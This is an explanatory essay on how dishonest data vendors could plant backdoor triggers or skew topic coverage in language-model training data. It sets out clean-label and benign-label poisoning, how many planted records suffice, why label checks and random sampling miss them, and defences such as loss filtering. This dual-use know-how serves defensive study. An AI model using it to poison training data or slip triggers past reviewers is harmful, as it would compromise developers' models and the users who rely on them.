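# Backdoor triggers and skewed coverage planted through vendor-written prompts and demonstrations

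## Who writes the prompts and model answers used in training

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. AI developers pay data vendors to judge which of two answers is better, and also to write the questions, dialogues and model answers used to train an assistant. Whoever writes the questions influences which words and subjects appear in the training data, and how often, so a dishonest vendor could plant a trigger or crowd out some subjects. How much room a vendor would have to do this depends on who writes which part of each training record, and developers divide that work in quite different ways.

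### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used to turn one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Other developers have since built on these steps.

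In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write demonstrations, which are example answers to given prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. A prompt is the user's side of the example, which can be a question, an instruction or the earlier turns of a dialogue. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its own assistant, reports that training counts errors only on the words of the answer. The model therefore learns to answer in a certain way when given a certain kind of prompt, and the prompts determine the circumstances in which it applies what it has learned.

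Next come rankings. The current model produces several answers to one prompt (four to nine for InstructGPT, two for Llama 2) and a person says which is better. From these judgements the developer trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training makes this quantity small:

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

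Here r is the score, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score increases relative to the other answer's.

The developer can then use the PPO algorithm. The assistant answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. DPO, which Meta used for Llama 3, trains the assistant directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

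The table shows invented records for these stages, and one for the scoring checklists that vendors now also sell.

| Record | Field | Invented content | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompt | How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk? | Vendor's worker, developer's staff, real user, AI model |
| SFT | Demonstration | About six minutes, starting from boiling water. | Vendor's worker, developer's staff, AI model |
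| Ranking | Prompt | Suggest a name for a bakery beside a canal. | Vendor's worker, developer's staff, real user, AI model |
| Ranking | Answers A and B | A: The Floating Loaf. B: Bakery. | Usually the model in training |
| Ranking | Choice | A is better. | Vendor's worker, developer's staff, AI model |
| PPO | Prompt only | Thank my neighbour for watering the plants. | Vendor's worker, developer's staff, real user, AI model |
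| Checklist | Criterion | Gives a time between five and seven minutes. | Specialist at a vendor, developer's staff, AI model |

The label is the judgement or target attached to the prompt, such as the demonstration in an SFT record or the choice in a ranking record. A PPO record has no human label, but someone still chose its prompt.

### Prompt writers in named datasets

OpenAI asked its contract labelers to write prompts for the first InstructGPT model because GPT-3 customers seldom submitted plain instructions. It recruited the team of about 40 through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that prospective customers had described in their applications for access.

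Ouyang and colleagues report that contract labelers supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts (89%) used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers also supplied 20% of the reward model's training prompts (6,623 of 33,207), but none of the 31,144 used for PPO, which all came from customers. The 89% overstates the amount of separate writing, because the team built several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples. Still, labelers wrote both the prompt and the demonstration in most SFT records, and SFT is the stage where the model copies human text most directly. Most of the labelers' text was in the prompts, which averaged 437 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 38 for the demonstrations.

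In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model. They both wrote every human message and picked one of two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while those on the red-teaming task, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, picked the more harmful one. The dialogue continued from the chosen reply, so each choice also became part of the next prompt. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons this way.

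These numbers suggest a large crowd, but at one point in the project roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers vetted those 20 mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter on the quality of the labels, and when they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' they found agreement of only about 63%. Somebody did read the prompts, then, though for liveliness and not for signs of tampering. (Researchers have since tested what a dishonest person in this double role could do.)

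Meta bought the same combination in greater volume. Its annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two model answers, producing 1,418,091 comparisons. For SFT, it set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets in favour of 27,540 from its own vendor-based effort. In the samples printed in *Llama 2*, the annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. Meta noticed that different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, so a supplier's habits can evidently affect the finished model without anybody intending harm. To check quality, its researchers manually compared the human answers with the model's own in 180 examples, which is a small sample for finding anything rare.

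A year later, models were writing most of the data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT. For some of these, the model invented programming problems after seeing random snippets of existing code. In the SFT data for languages other than English, human annotations made up 2.4% and model answers to the human annotators' prompts made up another 18.8%, so people still wrote the prompts for about a fifth of it. For mathematics, Meta also looked for skills the model was weak in and asked people to supply questions on them.

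Datasets from 2025 differ in who wrote their prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of conversations between users and chatbots. Three to five annotators judged each sample, but they did not write its opening prompt. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian preference dataset, native speakers wrote many of the prompts, and two independent groups of annotators then rated five model answers to each prompt. *TaP* (2025) used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 to generate prompts, and also used language models to judge preferences.

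### What vendors' workers write now

The most detailed recent account of the trade is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Much of it concerns Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 and investors valued at $10 billion two years later. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

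One worker joined a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts that someone might give a chatbot, then the ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made the response ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. The same person could write the prompt, the answer and the standard for grading the answer.

Other projects divide the labour. Some workers write only the checklists, called rubrics, while others grade the rubrics or use them to grade chatbot answers. Some write ideal answers, called "golden outputs", and may also have to write out each step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Clients often want prompts that their model cannot yet handle, so workers look for requests that make it fail. In the largest assignments, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of a fictional company and produce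 a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts, which a second team uses as the setting for hard tasks. All of that material can end up on the prompt side of the record.

Specialist rubrics have become a large product of their own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue. The survey gives cost as the main reason developers are trying to automate the writing of criteria.

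Customer secrecy and market concentration both affect the risk from a dishonest supplier. Managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and workers who learn its identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, so a lone worker with bad intentions would often not know whose model the data was for. The vendor's management does know, so secrecy offers little protection against the company itself or someone senior in it. Dzieza counts about half a dozen AI companies that buy this data in bulk. Rival developers use the same vendors, so one compromised supplier could reach more than one of them.

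A vendor also can't be sure where its text came from, even when each record names a worker. Data companies forbid workers to use AI because they sell verified human expertise, but one worker who was short of time told Dzieza that she had used chatbots to help with her prompts.

### Staff, users and AI models as sources of prompts

A developer could remove the outside supplier by keeping the writing in-house, which leaves only the risk from its own employees. But few companies employ as many specialists as some projects use, such as 262 physicians. In the Anthropic project, researchers wrote some text for a small set of test comparisons and left the training dialogues to the crowdworkers.

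Staff and vendors cannot easily imitate the prompt distribution that real users provide, meaning how often each kind of prompt occurs in the training data. Among OpenAI's customers, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text and 11.2% asked for brainstorming, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in public research datasets, made up only about 18%. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such datasets, FLAN and T0, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. InstructGPT had also been through the ranking stages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts. But its SFT-only predecessor also did slightly better than both models, and the researchers attributed part of the gap to the narrower range of the public data.

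Training on users' prompts puts their privacy at risk. In 2022, OpenAI took prompts only from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told customers that it might train on their data. It left out prompts from customers who were running the model in their own products, and it filtered personal information out of the training prompts. The practice has since grown much larger. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for 404 Media that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several possible replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the person's past uses of the chatbot, which can include where in the world that person may live. OpenAI filters the conversations for personal details and acknowledges that some get past the filter. Anthropic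 confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

In this arrangement the vendor's workers judge answers but do not write the prompts, so the vendor loses much of its influence over which prompts are used in training. Some of that influence passes to the users, any of whom could in principle submit text meant to affect training. OpenAI's 2022 procedure capped each user ID at 200 prompts and removed prompts that shared a long opening. The aim was variety, but the cap also limited what any single account could contribute. Someone must still select which chats go into the training set, and a vendor that does this regains much of its influence over the prompt distribution.

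AI-generated prompts cost little and have no obvious human author to distrust. But the model that generates them needs starting material, such as code snippets, a list of topics or prompts that people wrote earlier. Trusting the prompts therefore means trusting both that material and the model's own training.

### A harmless example of a trigger

A supplier that writes both prompts and demonstrations is well placed to plant a backdoor, because it can put the trigger and the behavior it sets off in the same training records. Suppose a cooking assistant answers in plain prose, except that it replies in rhyme whenever the prompt contains the word "marmalade". The rhyming is the backdoor, and the word is a trigger phrase. If the assistant instead rhymed in reply to any question about preserves, however the user worded it, it would have a topic trigger. A reviewer who opens one of the training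 records finds a correct recipe that happens to rhyme, so checking records one at a time can miss the pattern.

Researchers describe such attacks with two numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset that was planted. If 50 of 10,000 demonstrations in the SFT data are planted, the rate is 0.5%. Researchers have to name the dataset, because the same 50 would be 0.005% of a mix of a million examples. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If an assistant has been trained to rhyme when asked about marmalade, and it rhymes on 90 of 100 marmalade questions, the attack success rate is 90%.

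The marmalade supplier is invented, and none of the episodes above is a case of sabotage. Meta's remark about vendors was about quality, and the contractors reading ChatGPT conversations raise a privacy question. In experiments on planted triggers, researchers act as the dishonest supplier. Their results can show what such a supplier could do to a model, but not whether any real vendor has done it.

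## What a label check examines and what it misses

A developer inspecting purchased data will probably start with the labels. In a label check, a reviewer decides whether each prompt's label is right, for example whether a film review marked "positive" is positive. This finds careless work and some sabotage. But the reviewer doesn't ask why the vendor wrote that prompt and not another, and a dishonest vendor may be able to do damage through the choice of prompts alone.

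### Prompts and labels as separate choices

Let x be a prompt and y its label. The chance of drawing a particular pair from the training data is then a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

A label check tests only p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the prompt x. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines a label as clean if a person who saw the same x would give it the same label. Whoever writes the prompts sets p(x), the distribution of prompts, and a perfect score on the labels is no evidence about that distribution.

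This would matter little if models learned only from whole prompts, but they also learn from parts of prompts, such as single words and phrases. For a phrase f, the association in the data is

p(y|f) = Σ p(x|f) p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all the prompts that contain the phrase. A reviewer can confirm every p(y|x) in that sum. The weights p(x|f) depend on which prompts the vendor chose to put the phrase in.

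Suppose a developer orders 10,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, to train a model that marks reviews "positive" or "negative". In 100 of them the vendor includes the phrase "a wet afternoon", and all 100 praise the film. "Positive" is the right label every time, so a reviewer who read all 100 would find no mistakes. In ordinary writing the phrase has almost nothing to do with whether the critic liked the film. In this dataset it predicts "positive" perfectly. A model could learn to treat it as a sign of praise, and then mark a hostile review "positive" because somebody had put the phrase in it. (How readily models do this is a matter for experiments, which the next section covers.)

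Relabelling doesn't help, because the developer's own staff would mark the same 100 reviews "positive". *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "clean-label" attack, assumed a similar arrangement in which the attacker supplied the inputs and a certified authority labelled them.

The split between p(x) and p(y|x) is less clear for demonstrations, because a question has many acceptable answers and the reviewer sees only one. The rhyming marmalade recipes change p(y|x) as well as p(x), since honest writers would seldom rhyme, but no single recipe is wrong. A label check on free text therefore tests only part of p(y|x), and a vendor that also writes the demonstrations can get more past it than the film review example suggests.

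Correct labels are also provably not enough to prevent an attack. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) analyses an attacker who may add any number of training examples as long as every label is correct. In one of its examples, the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label of every point is "negative". The learning rule marks the widest gap between training points as "positive", because no example there contradicts it. To get a particular point misclassified, the attacker adds correctly labelled points everywhere except in the gap around it, until that gap is the widest and the rule marks the point as positive.

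Overall accuracy stays high, because with enough data even the widest gap is narrow. A more cautious rule, which marks as positive only the shortest stretch that covers the known positive examples, is not vulnerable to this attack. The attack's success therefore depends largely on how a learner labels regions where it has no data, and a developer training a large language model can't control that as precisely. The example also involves only one chosen input, while a backdoor should work on any input that contains the trigger.

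### The same skew in honest data

Crowdworkers have produced the "wet afternoon" pattern by accident. Each prompt in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second must be true given the first, must be false, or could be either. Workers received the first sentence and a label, and wrote the second sentence to fit.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label, though it should have done little better than guessing. Words like "nobody" and "cat" were associated with the label "contradiction", in the case of "cat" probably because so many of the photographs behind the first sentences showed dogs.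 *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 85.2% of the second sentences that mentioned "video games" also had that label.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that these patterns don't make any particular example incorrect, and they locate the problem in the distribution of the samples, p(x). Models of the time seem to have relied on the patterns. The best of the three models they retrained scored 93.4% on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the others, though some of the others may simply have been harder.

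Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how such a skew arises from a writer's habits. Take a word that is equally common in positive and negative texts. A writer drafts examples honestly, but whenever the word turns up in a negative one, throws the draft away with probability r. All the positive drafts with the word survive, and a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so

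p(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

The result is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5, and 100% when r = 1, as in the film reviews. The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so ordering more data from the same writers doesn't change the skew. Gardner and colleagues were thinking of unconscious bias and don't suggest that people really write this way, but the arithmetic is the same for a vendor that discards drafts on purpose.

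The problem remained when AI models replaced the workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the second sentences the models wrote chose the right label 86% to 96% of the time. These classifiers were stronger than the one from 2018, so their higher accuracy does not prove that the models' writing was more skewed than the workers'.

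### What a reviewer would see in four cases

The chance of catching planted data depends on what is wrong with it. The records in the table are invented.

| What the vendor plants | What the reviewer sees | Can a label check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A review that calls the film unbearable, marked "positive" | Yes, if the reviewer opens that record |
| Correct label | A review that praises the film and mentions a wet afternoon, marked "positive" | No |
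| Harmless but wrong answer | A question about thickening soup, with a polite answer about freezing it | Only if the reviewer judges correctness as well as safety |
| Missing or excess subjects | No record at all, or a great many good answers on one subject | No |

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". Anyone who reads it will suspect something. A wrong label is much less conspicuous in preference data. Honest people disagree so often about which of two answers is better, as Anthropic's researchers did with their crowdworkers, that a planted choice could easily pass as a difference of taste.

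Correct labels conceal the attack but also tend to weaken it. Kirci and Gursoy explain that the text of a correctly labelled example already fits its label, so the model is less likely to associate the label with the trigger. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that these clean-label backdoors often need a higher poisoning rate than those with flipped labels. *HalluProbe* (2026) also describes them as generally weaker, though defences that look for inconsistent labels are less effective against them.

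It is sometimes unclear whether a published attack kept its labels correct. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, researchers seldom ask people to relabel the altered texts. Instead, they keep the visible change small and assume that the original label still holds.

Poisoning a dataset with harmless but wrong answers is called benign-label poisoning. *The 'Sure' Trap* distinguishes it from clean-label poisoning because the attacker replaces the proper answer with a safe, cooperative one. A reviewer told to screen for dangerous content would pass such a record, but one told to check whether the user got what they asked for would reject it.

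A reviewer who checks records one at a time cannot detect missing subjects, because those subjects have no records. Detecting an excess requires counting the prompts by subject and comparing the totals with an independent estimate of the right prompt distribution, p(x), such as one based on a log of what real users ask.

### What a random sample turns up

A label check can only catch wrong labels in records that somebody reads. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records, of which 250 are planted, and the developer's staff review 1,000 at random. The expected number of planted records in the sample is

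1,000 × 250 / 100,000 = 2.5

The chance that the 1,000 sampled records include no planted ones is about (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 8%, so the reviewers have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. With only 50 planted records, that chance falls to about 40%. If 50 of Meta's 27,540 SFT examples had been planted, the 180 that its researchers checked by hand would have had a 28% chance of including at least one.

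A reviewer can also read a planted record without catching it, because if the label is correct, the reviewer simply marks it correct. To notice the phrase, a reviewer would have to see it at least twice and remember it. The chance that the sample contains two or more planted records is about 71%, but if ten people split the reading equally, the chance that at least one of them gets two or more is less than a quarter.

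The overall error rate also does little to reveal planted records, even when their labels are wrong. If 5% of the honest labels contain mistakes, reviewers should expect about 50 errors in 1,000 records. The planted records raise that to about 52, but chance alone commonly moves the count by about seven in either direction. Reviewers can detect the planted records only if they look at individual errors and ask whether they were deliberate.

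Correctly labelled planted records lower a delivery's error rate. Suppose all 250 arrived in one vendor's delivery of 5,000 records, and the other 4,750 had the usual 5% of mistakes. The delivery's error rate would be 4.75%, so a developer that ranked its suppliers by accuracy would put the dishonest vendor slightly ahead of an honest one at 5%.

### How few planted records are enough

The choice of 250 comes from the largest pretraining experiment on this question so far. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered through the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger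 phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack remained about as strong even though the poisoning rate fell more than twentyfold. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

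Vendors mostly supply data for the later stages of training, so the fine-tuning results are closer to their case. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of planted examples. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German after a trigger. The attack success rate exceeded 80% with between 50 and 90 planted records, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records.

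Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. A random sample of 1,000 records from the largest would have about a 40% to 60% chance of including at least one planted record.

In the German experiment with 1,000 records, the number of planted examples needed to exceed 80% ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The researchers fitted a formula to the results in which the required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is extremely slow growth, but they warn that many other formulas would fit the same range.

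Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, had proved a similar result for simple classifiers that have more capacity than the clean data requires. The number of planted examples sufficient to create a backdoor depends on how flexible the classifier is and how reliable the backdoor must be, not on the amount of clean data. Intuitively, clean examples lack the trigger, so adding more of them does not counteract what the classifier learns from the planted ones. Manoj and Blum also show that a backdoor is impossible in some learning problems, but nobody has shown that training a language model is one of them.

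All of these numbers come from planted records that a label check could in principle catch. Manoj and Blum assume false labels. Souly and colleagues planted harmful answers, or German answers to English questions, in fine-tuning data, and a reviewer who opened one would have noticed. Attacks that use correctly labelled records are usually weaker, so 50 to 90 such records might not have the same effect.

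### Whether the backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues do not claim to have carried an attack through a complete, realistic training process. When they put the planted examples at the beginning of fine-tuning and followed them with a long run of clean data, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. For two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples brought the rate below 30%. These were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the planted behaviour. A developer that didn't know what the vendor had planted might not have examples so well suited to removing it.

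A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did follow backdoors through the whole process. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The finished models were agents that issued commands to a computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them issue an attacker's command. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was a type of ordinary file path, and on 10.5% if it was an unusual string of characters.

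But 0.1% of that corpus was roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor, the rate for the unusual string was 1.4%. So 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor measured straight after pretraining, but a harmful one that survives into a finished product may take far more.

There is also little evidence about how practical it is to infiltrate a data vendor. Souly and colleagues mention that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that how feasibly an adversary could infiltrate them has been studied less than the poisoning of public web pages. In its summary of the work, Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any of their text into the training data, rather than the number of examples they need, and a data vendor already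 has that access by contract.

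## Correctly labelled examples that teach a trigger phrase

In 2023 two research groups tested whether a language model would learn, as in the "wet afternoon" film reviews, that a harmless phrase determines the answer. In both experiments it did, even when every planted label was correct. One group also tried wrong labels, which worked considerably better. Both groups used models that are now old, and their correctly labelled examples all came from classification tasks, where the model picks from a short list of answers.

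### A phrase that turns a text positive

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained versions of T5, an openly available language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data covered ten tasks, five on sentiment (such as whether the writer likes a film) and five on toxicity (such as whether a comment is abusive). Each task had about 500 examples, and they trained each model on the whole set ten times.

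The researchers planted between 20 and 400 examples in five of the ten tasks. Every planted text contained the phrase "James Bond", a stand-in for any name an attacker might care about, and had the positive label, such as "positive" for a review or "not toxic" for a comment. These labels were correct in one version of the experiment and wrong in the other, where the texts were negative. The ten tasks had about 5,000 examples in total, so 100 planted examples make a poisoning rate of roughly 2%.

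Wan and colleagues tested the models on thirteen tasks not used in training, four on sentiment and nine on things like threats, insults and hate speech. They inserted the trigger phrase into negative examples and counted how often the model classified the text as positive.

With 100 planted examples, the models misclassified 55.6% of these texts when the planted labels were correct and 92.8% when they were wrong. With correct labels, the rate rose to 71.6% at 200 examples and 77.6% at 400, still below the rate for 100 wrongly labelled examples. Fewer than 100 correctly labelled examples had little effect.

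Some of those errors would have happened anyway, because any classifier sometimes mistakes an insult for a harmless remark. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the set-up with newer models and measured an error rate of about 20% for a phrase that nobody had planted. If T5's ordinary error rate was similar, 55.6% still indicates a large effect. But the 770-million-parameter T5 reached only 24.8% with correct labels, and most of that could be ordinary error.

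### Why the choice of text matters when the label is right

A model much simpler than T5 shows why correct labels are weaker, and why some correctly labelled texts do far more than others. Wan and colleagues consider a classifier that only counts phrases:

p = σ( w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )

Here p is the probability that the text is positive, xᵢ is the number of times phrase i occurs, and wᵢ is the weight the classifier has learned for that phrase. A phrase with a large positive weight pushes the verdict towards "positive". The attacker wants the trigger's weight, w_T, to be large enough to outweigh everything else in a hostile text.

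Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier predicted the label. For a text labelled "positive", the gradient for the trigger's weight is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T (1 − p)

Training moves the weight in the opposite direction, so w_T rises in proportion to x_T (1 − p). If the phrase occurs once, this product is 0.05 for a glowing review that the classifier already rates 95% likely to be positive. For a lukewarm but favourable review rated 50%, it is 0.5, so w_T rises ten times as much. For a hostile review mislabelled as positive and rated 5%, it is 0.95.

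A label check would pass both the glowing review and the lukewarm one, but a vendor would need to plant far fewer lukewarm reviews than glowing ones.

Wan and colleagues chose their planted texts on this principle, using a separate language model to estimate p because an outside attacker would not have the developer's model. Many of the "positive" texts their search found were mislabelled negative texts, which the researchers removed by hand. The remaining texts were often only marginally positive. Their labels were correct, but a second reviewer might have disagreed with some of them, so a label check has a slightly better chance of catching these texts than the term "correctly labelled" implies.

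The principle only partly held for T5, which does much more than count phrases. In a comparison using wrongly labelled planted examples, randomly chosen texts beat the selected ones on unseen sentiment tasks, 83.8% to 69.2%. On unseen toxicity tasks, the random texts scored only 37.7%, against 70.7% for the selected ones. Selection seems to have mattered mainly for spreading the association beyond the kind of text it was planted in.

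### Spreading planted examples over many tasks

A second experiment by the same group tested more directly whether the trigger's effect spread across tasks. The aim was to make the model fail at any task, such as summarising, translating or answering a question, whenever the trigger phrase appeared. The planted answers just repeated the trigger phrase, so a reviewer who opened one of these records would have seen at once that it was wrong.

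The training data covered 756 tasks, with another 119 held back for testing. Wan and colleagues kept the number of planted examples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them. With all of them in two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores on the unseen tasks by 10.6 points. The attack had barely worked, since the same insertion lowered a clean model's scores by 8.1 points. The clean model lost points because putting a new name into a text makes some of the reference answers wrong. With the examples spread over 18 tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs. With 36 tasks, it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0.

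Training on the phrase in 36 tasks rather than two plausibly teaches a model something about the phrase itself instead of about the particular tasks. If so, a supplier who writes prompts for a single narrow task is less dangerous to the rest of the assistant than one who writes prompts of every kind. Wan and colleagues did not try correct labels in this experiment, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for them.

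The results on model size also differ between the two experiments. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* repeats the finding that larger models seemed more susceptible. This was true in the sentiment and toxicity experiment, where the 3-billion-parameter model had more than double the error rate of the smallest one. In the experiment on arbitrary tasks, however, the smallest model lost 36.9 points on average and the largest lost 25.0.

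### Filtering by loss and stopping early

Training loss can help a developer look for planted data. Once a model has learned the task a little, an example with a wrong label should have a high loss. Wan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over data containing 100 wrongly labelled planted examples, ranked every training example by its loss, and removed examples starting with the highest loss.

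Removing 6.3% of the training data eliminated half the planted examples. In a set of about 5,000, that meant removing about 315 examples, roughly five ordinary ones for every planted one. Retraining on the rest cut the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 35.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by 3.0%.

The method depends heavily on which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, is used to compute the losses. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, the researchers would have had to discard 22.4% of it to remove half the planted examples. After six passes over the data, the figure was 53.2%, slightly worse than discarding examples at random, because the model had by then learned the planted examples too and their losses were no longer unusually high. A developer who doesn't know which examples are planted has no direct way to tell which checkpoint to use.

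Stopping training early weakens the attack because models learn the planted association more slowly than the task. After two passes through the training data, the misclassification rate was 21.4%, close to the ordinary error rate that Sivapiromrat and colleagues later measured, and accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten passes. Training for all ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate gave a misclassification rate of 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. These figures come from attacks using wrongly labelled examples, but Wan and colleagues found that stopping early also weakened the attack using correctly labelled ones.

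Wan and colleagues did not test the loss filter on correctly labelled examples. Sivapiromrat and colleagues write that such filters fail against these examples because correct labels produce a lower loss. That may be too pessimistic for the examples Wan and colleagues planted. They chose texts that a model would tend to get wrong, which should have a high loss early in training, as should many honest borderline cases.

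A more recent filter, *GradSentry* (2026), measures how evenly each example's gradient (the change that training on the example would make to the model) is spread over different directions. It assesses each example on its own, whereas many earlier filters compare examples with one another to find outliers.

### A trigger in the instruction

Wan and colleagues put their trigger in the text that the model had to classify. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the instruction before the text as the trigger, such as a question asking whether a review is positive.

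Xu and colleagues used four datasets: film reviews, forum posts that might be hate speech, tweets sorted by emotion, and questions sorted by type. For each dataset, they picked a target label and selected 1% of the training examples (between 32 and 77 records). They replaced the instruction in those records with a differently worded one and left the texts and labels unchanged. The attack succeeded if the model, when given the new instruction, assigned the target label to texts that belonged under another label.

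In the paper's attack, the labels of planted records must be "correct and unmodified". ChatGPT wrote the main set of replacement instructions after seeing examples with flipped labels, but those examples did not go into the training data. The requirement guarantees that the label fits the text, but not that it answers the new instruction. One variant replaced the instruction with an irrelevant question about applying for a PhD, which "positive" doesn't answer. Someone who read the whole prompt would probably notice the mismatch, but someone who compared only the review with its label would not. The instructions from ChatGPT read like sensible requests for the same task, so they are the better test of what a label check would miss.

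With those instructions, the attack success rate on FLAN-T5, a T5 model already trained to follow instructions, was 99.3% for film reviews, 94.5% for hate speech, 88.5% for emotions and 99.1% for question types. The abstract gives the rate as over 90% across the four datasets, which is true of the average (95.4%) but not of the emotion dataset. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed within a percentage point of the clean model's.

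Rewriting the whole instruction gave average success rates from 66% to 95% on the same data. Adding a word or phrase to the existing instruction averaged between 12% and 61%, depending on what was added, and altering only the text averaged between 17% and 46%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions give more weight to them than to the text that follows.

These rates are far higher than Wan and colleagues' 55.6%, but Xu and colleagues measured success on new examples of the task they had poisoned, while Wan and colleagues measured it on tasks the model had never seen. The attacks also differ in who can set off the backdoor. A backdoor triggered by a famous name would affect ordinary users, because anybody might mention the name in a message. One triggered by an unusual instruction does nothing until somebody gives the model that instruction. A person who posts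 abuse on a forum doesn't write the instruction for the forum's hate-speech filter, and so could not set off this backdoor without help from whoever does.

Xu and colleagues tested the poisoned models on 15 further datasets for other tasks, including logical inference and working out what a pronoun refers to, and found that the models often still gave the original target label. For example, a model that had learned to say "yes" when asked about film reviews could also say "yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another.

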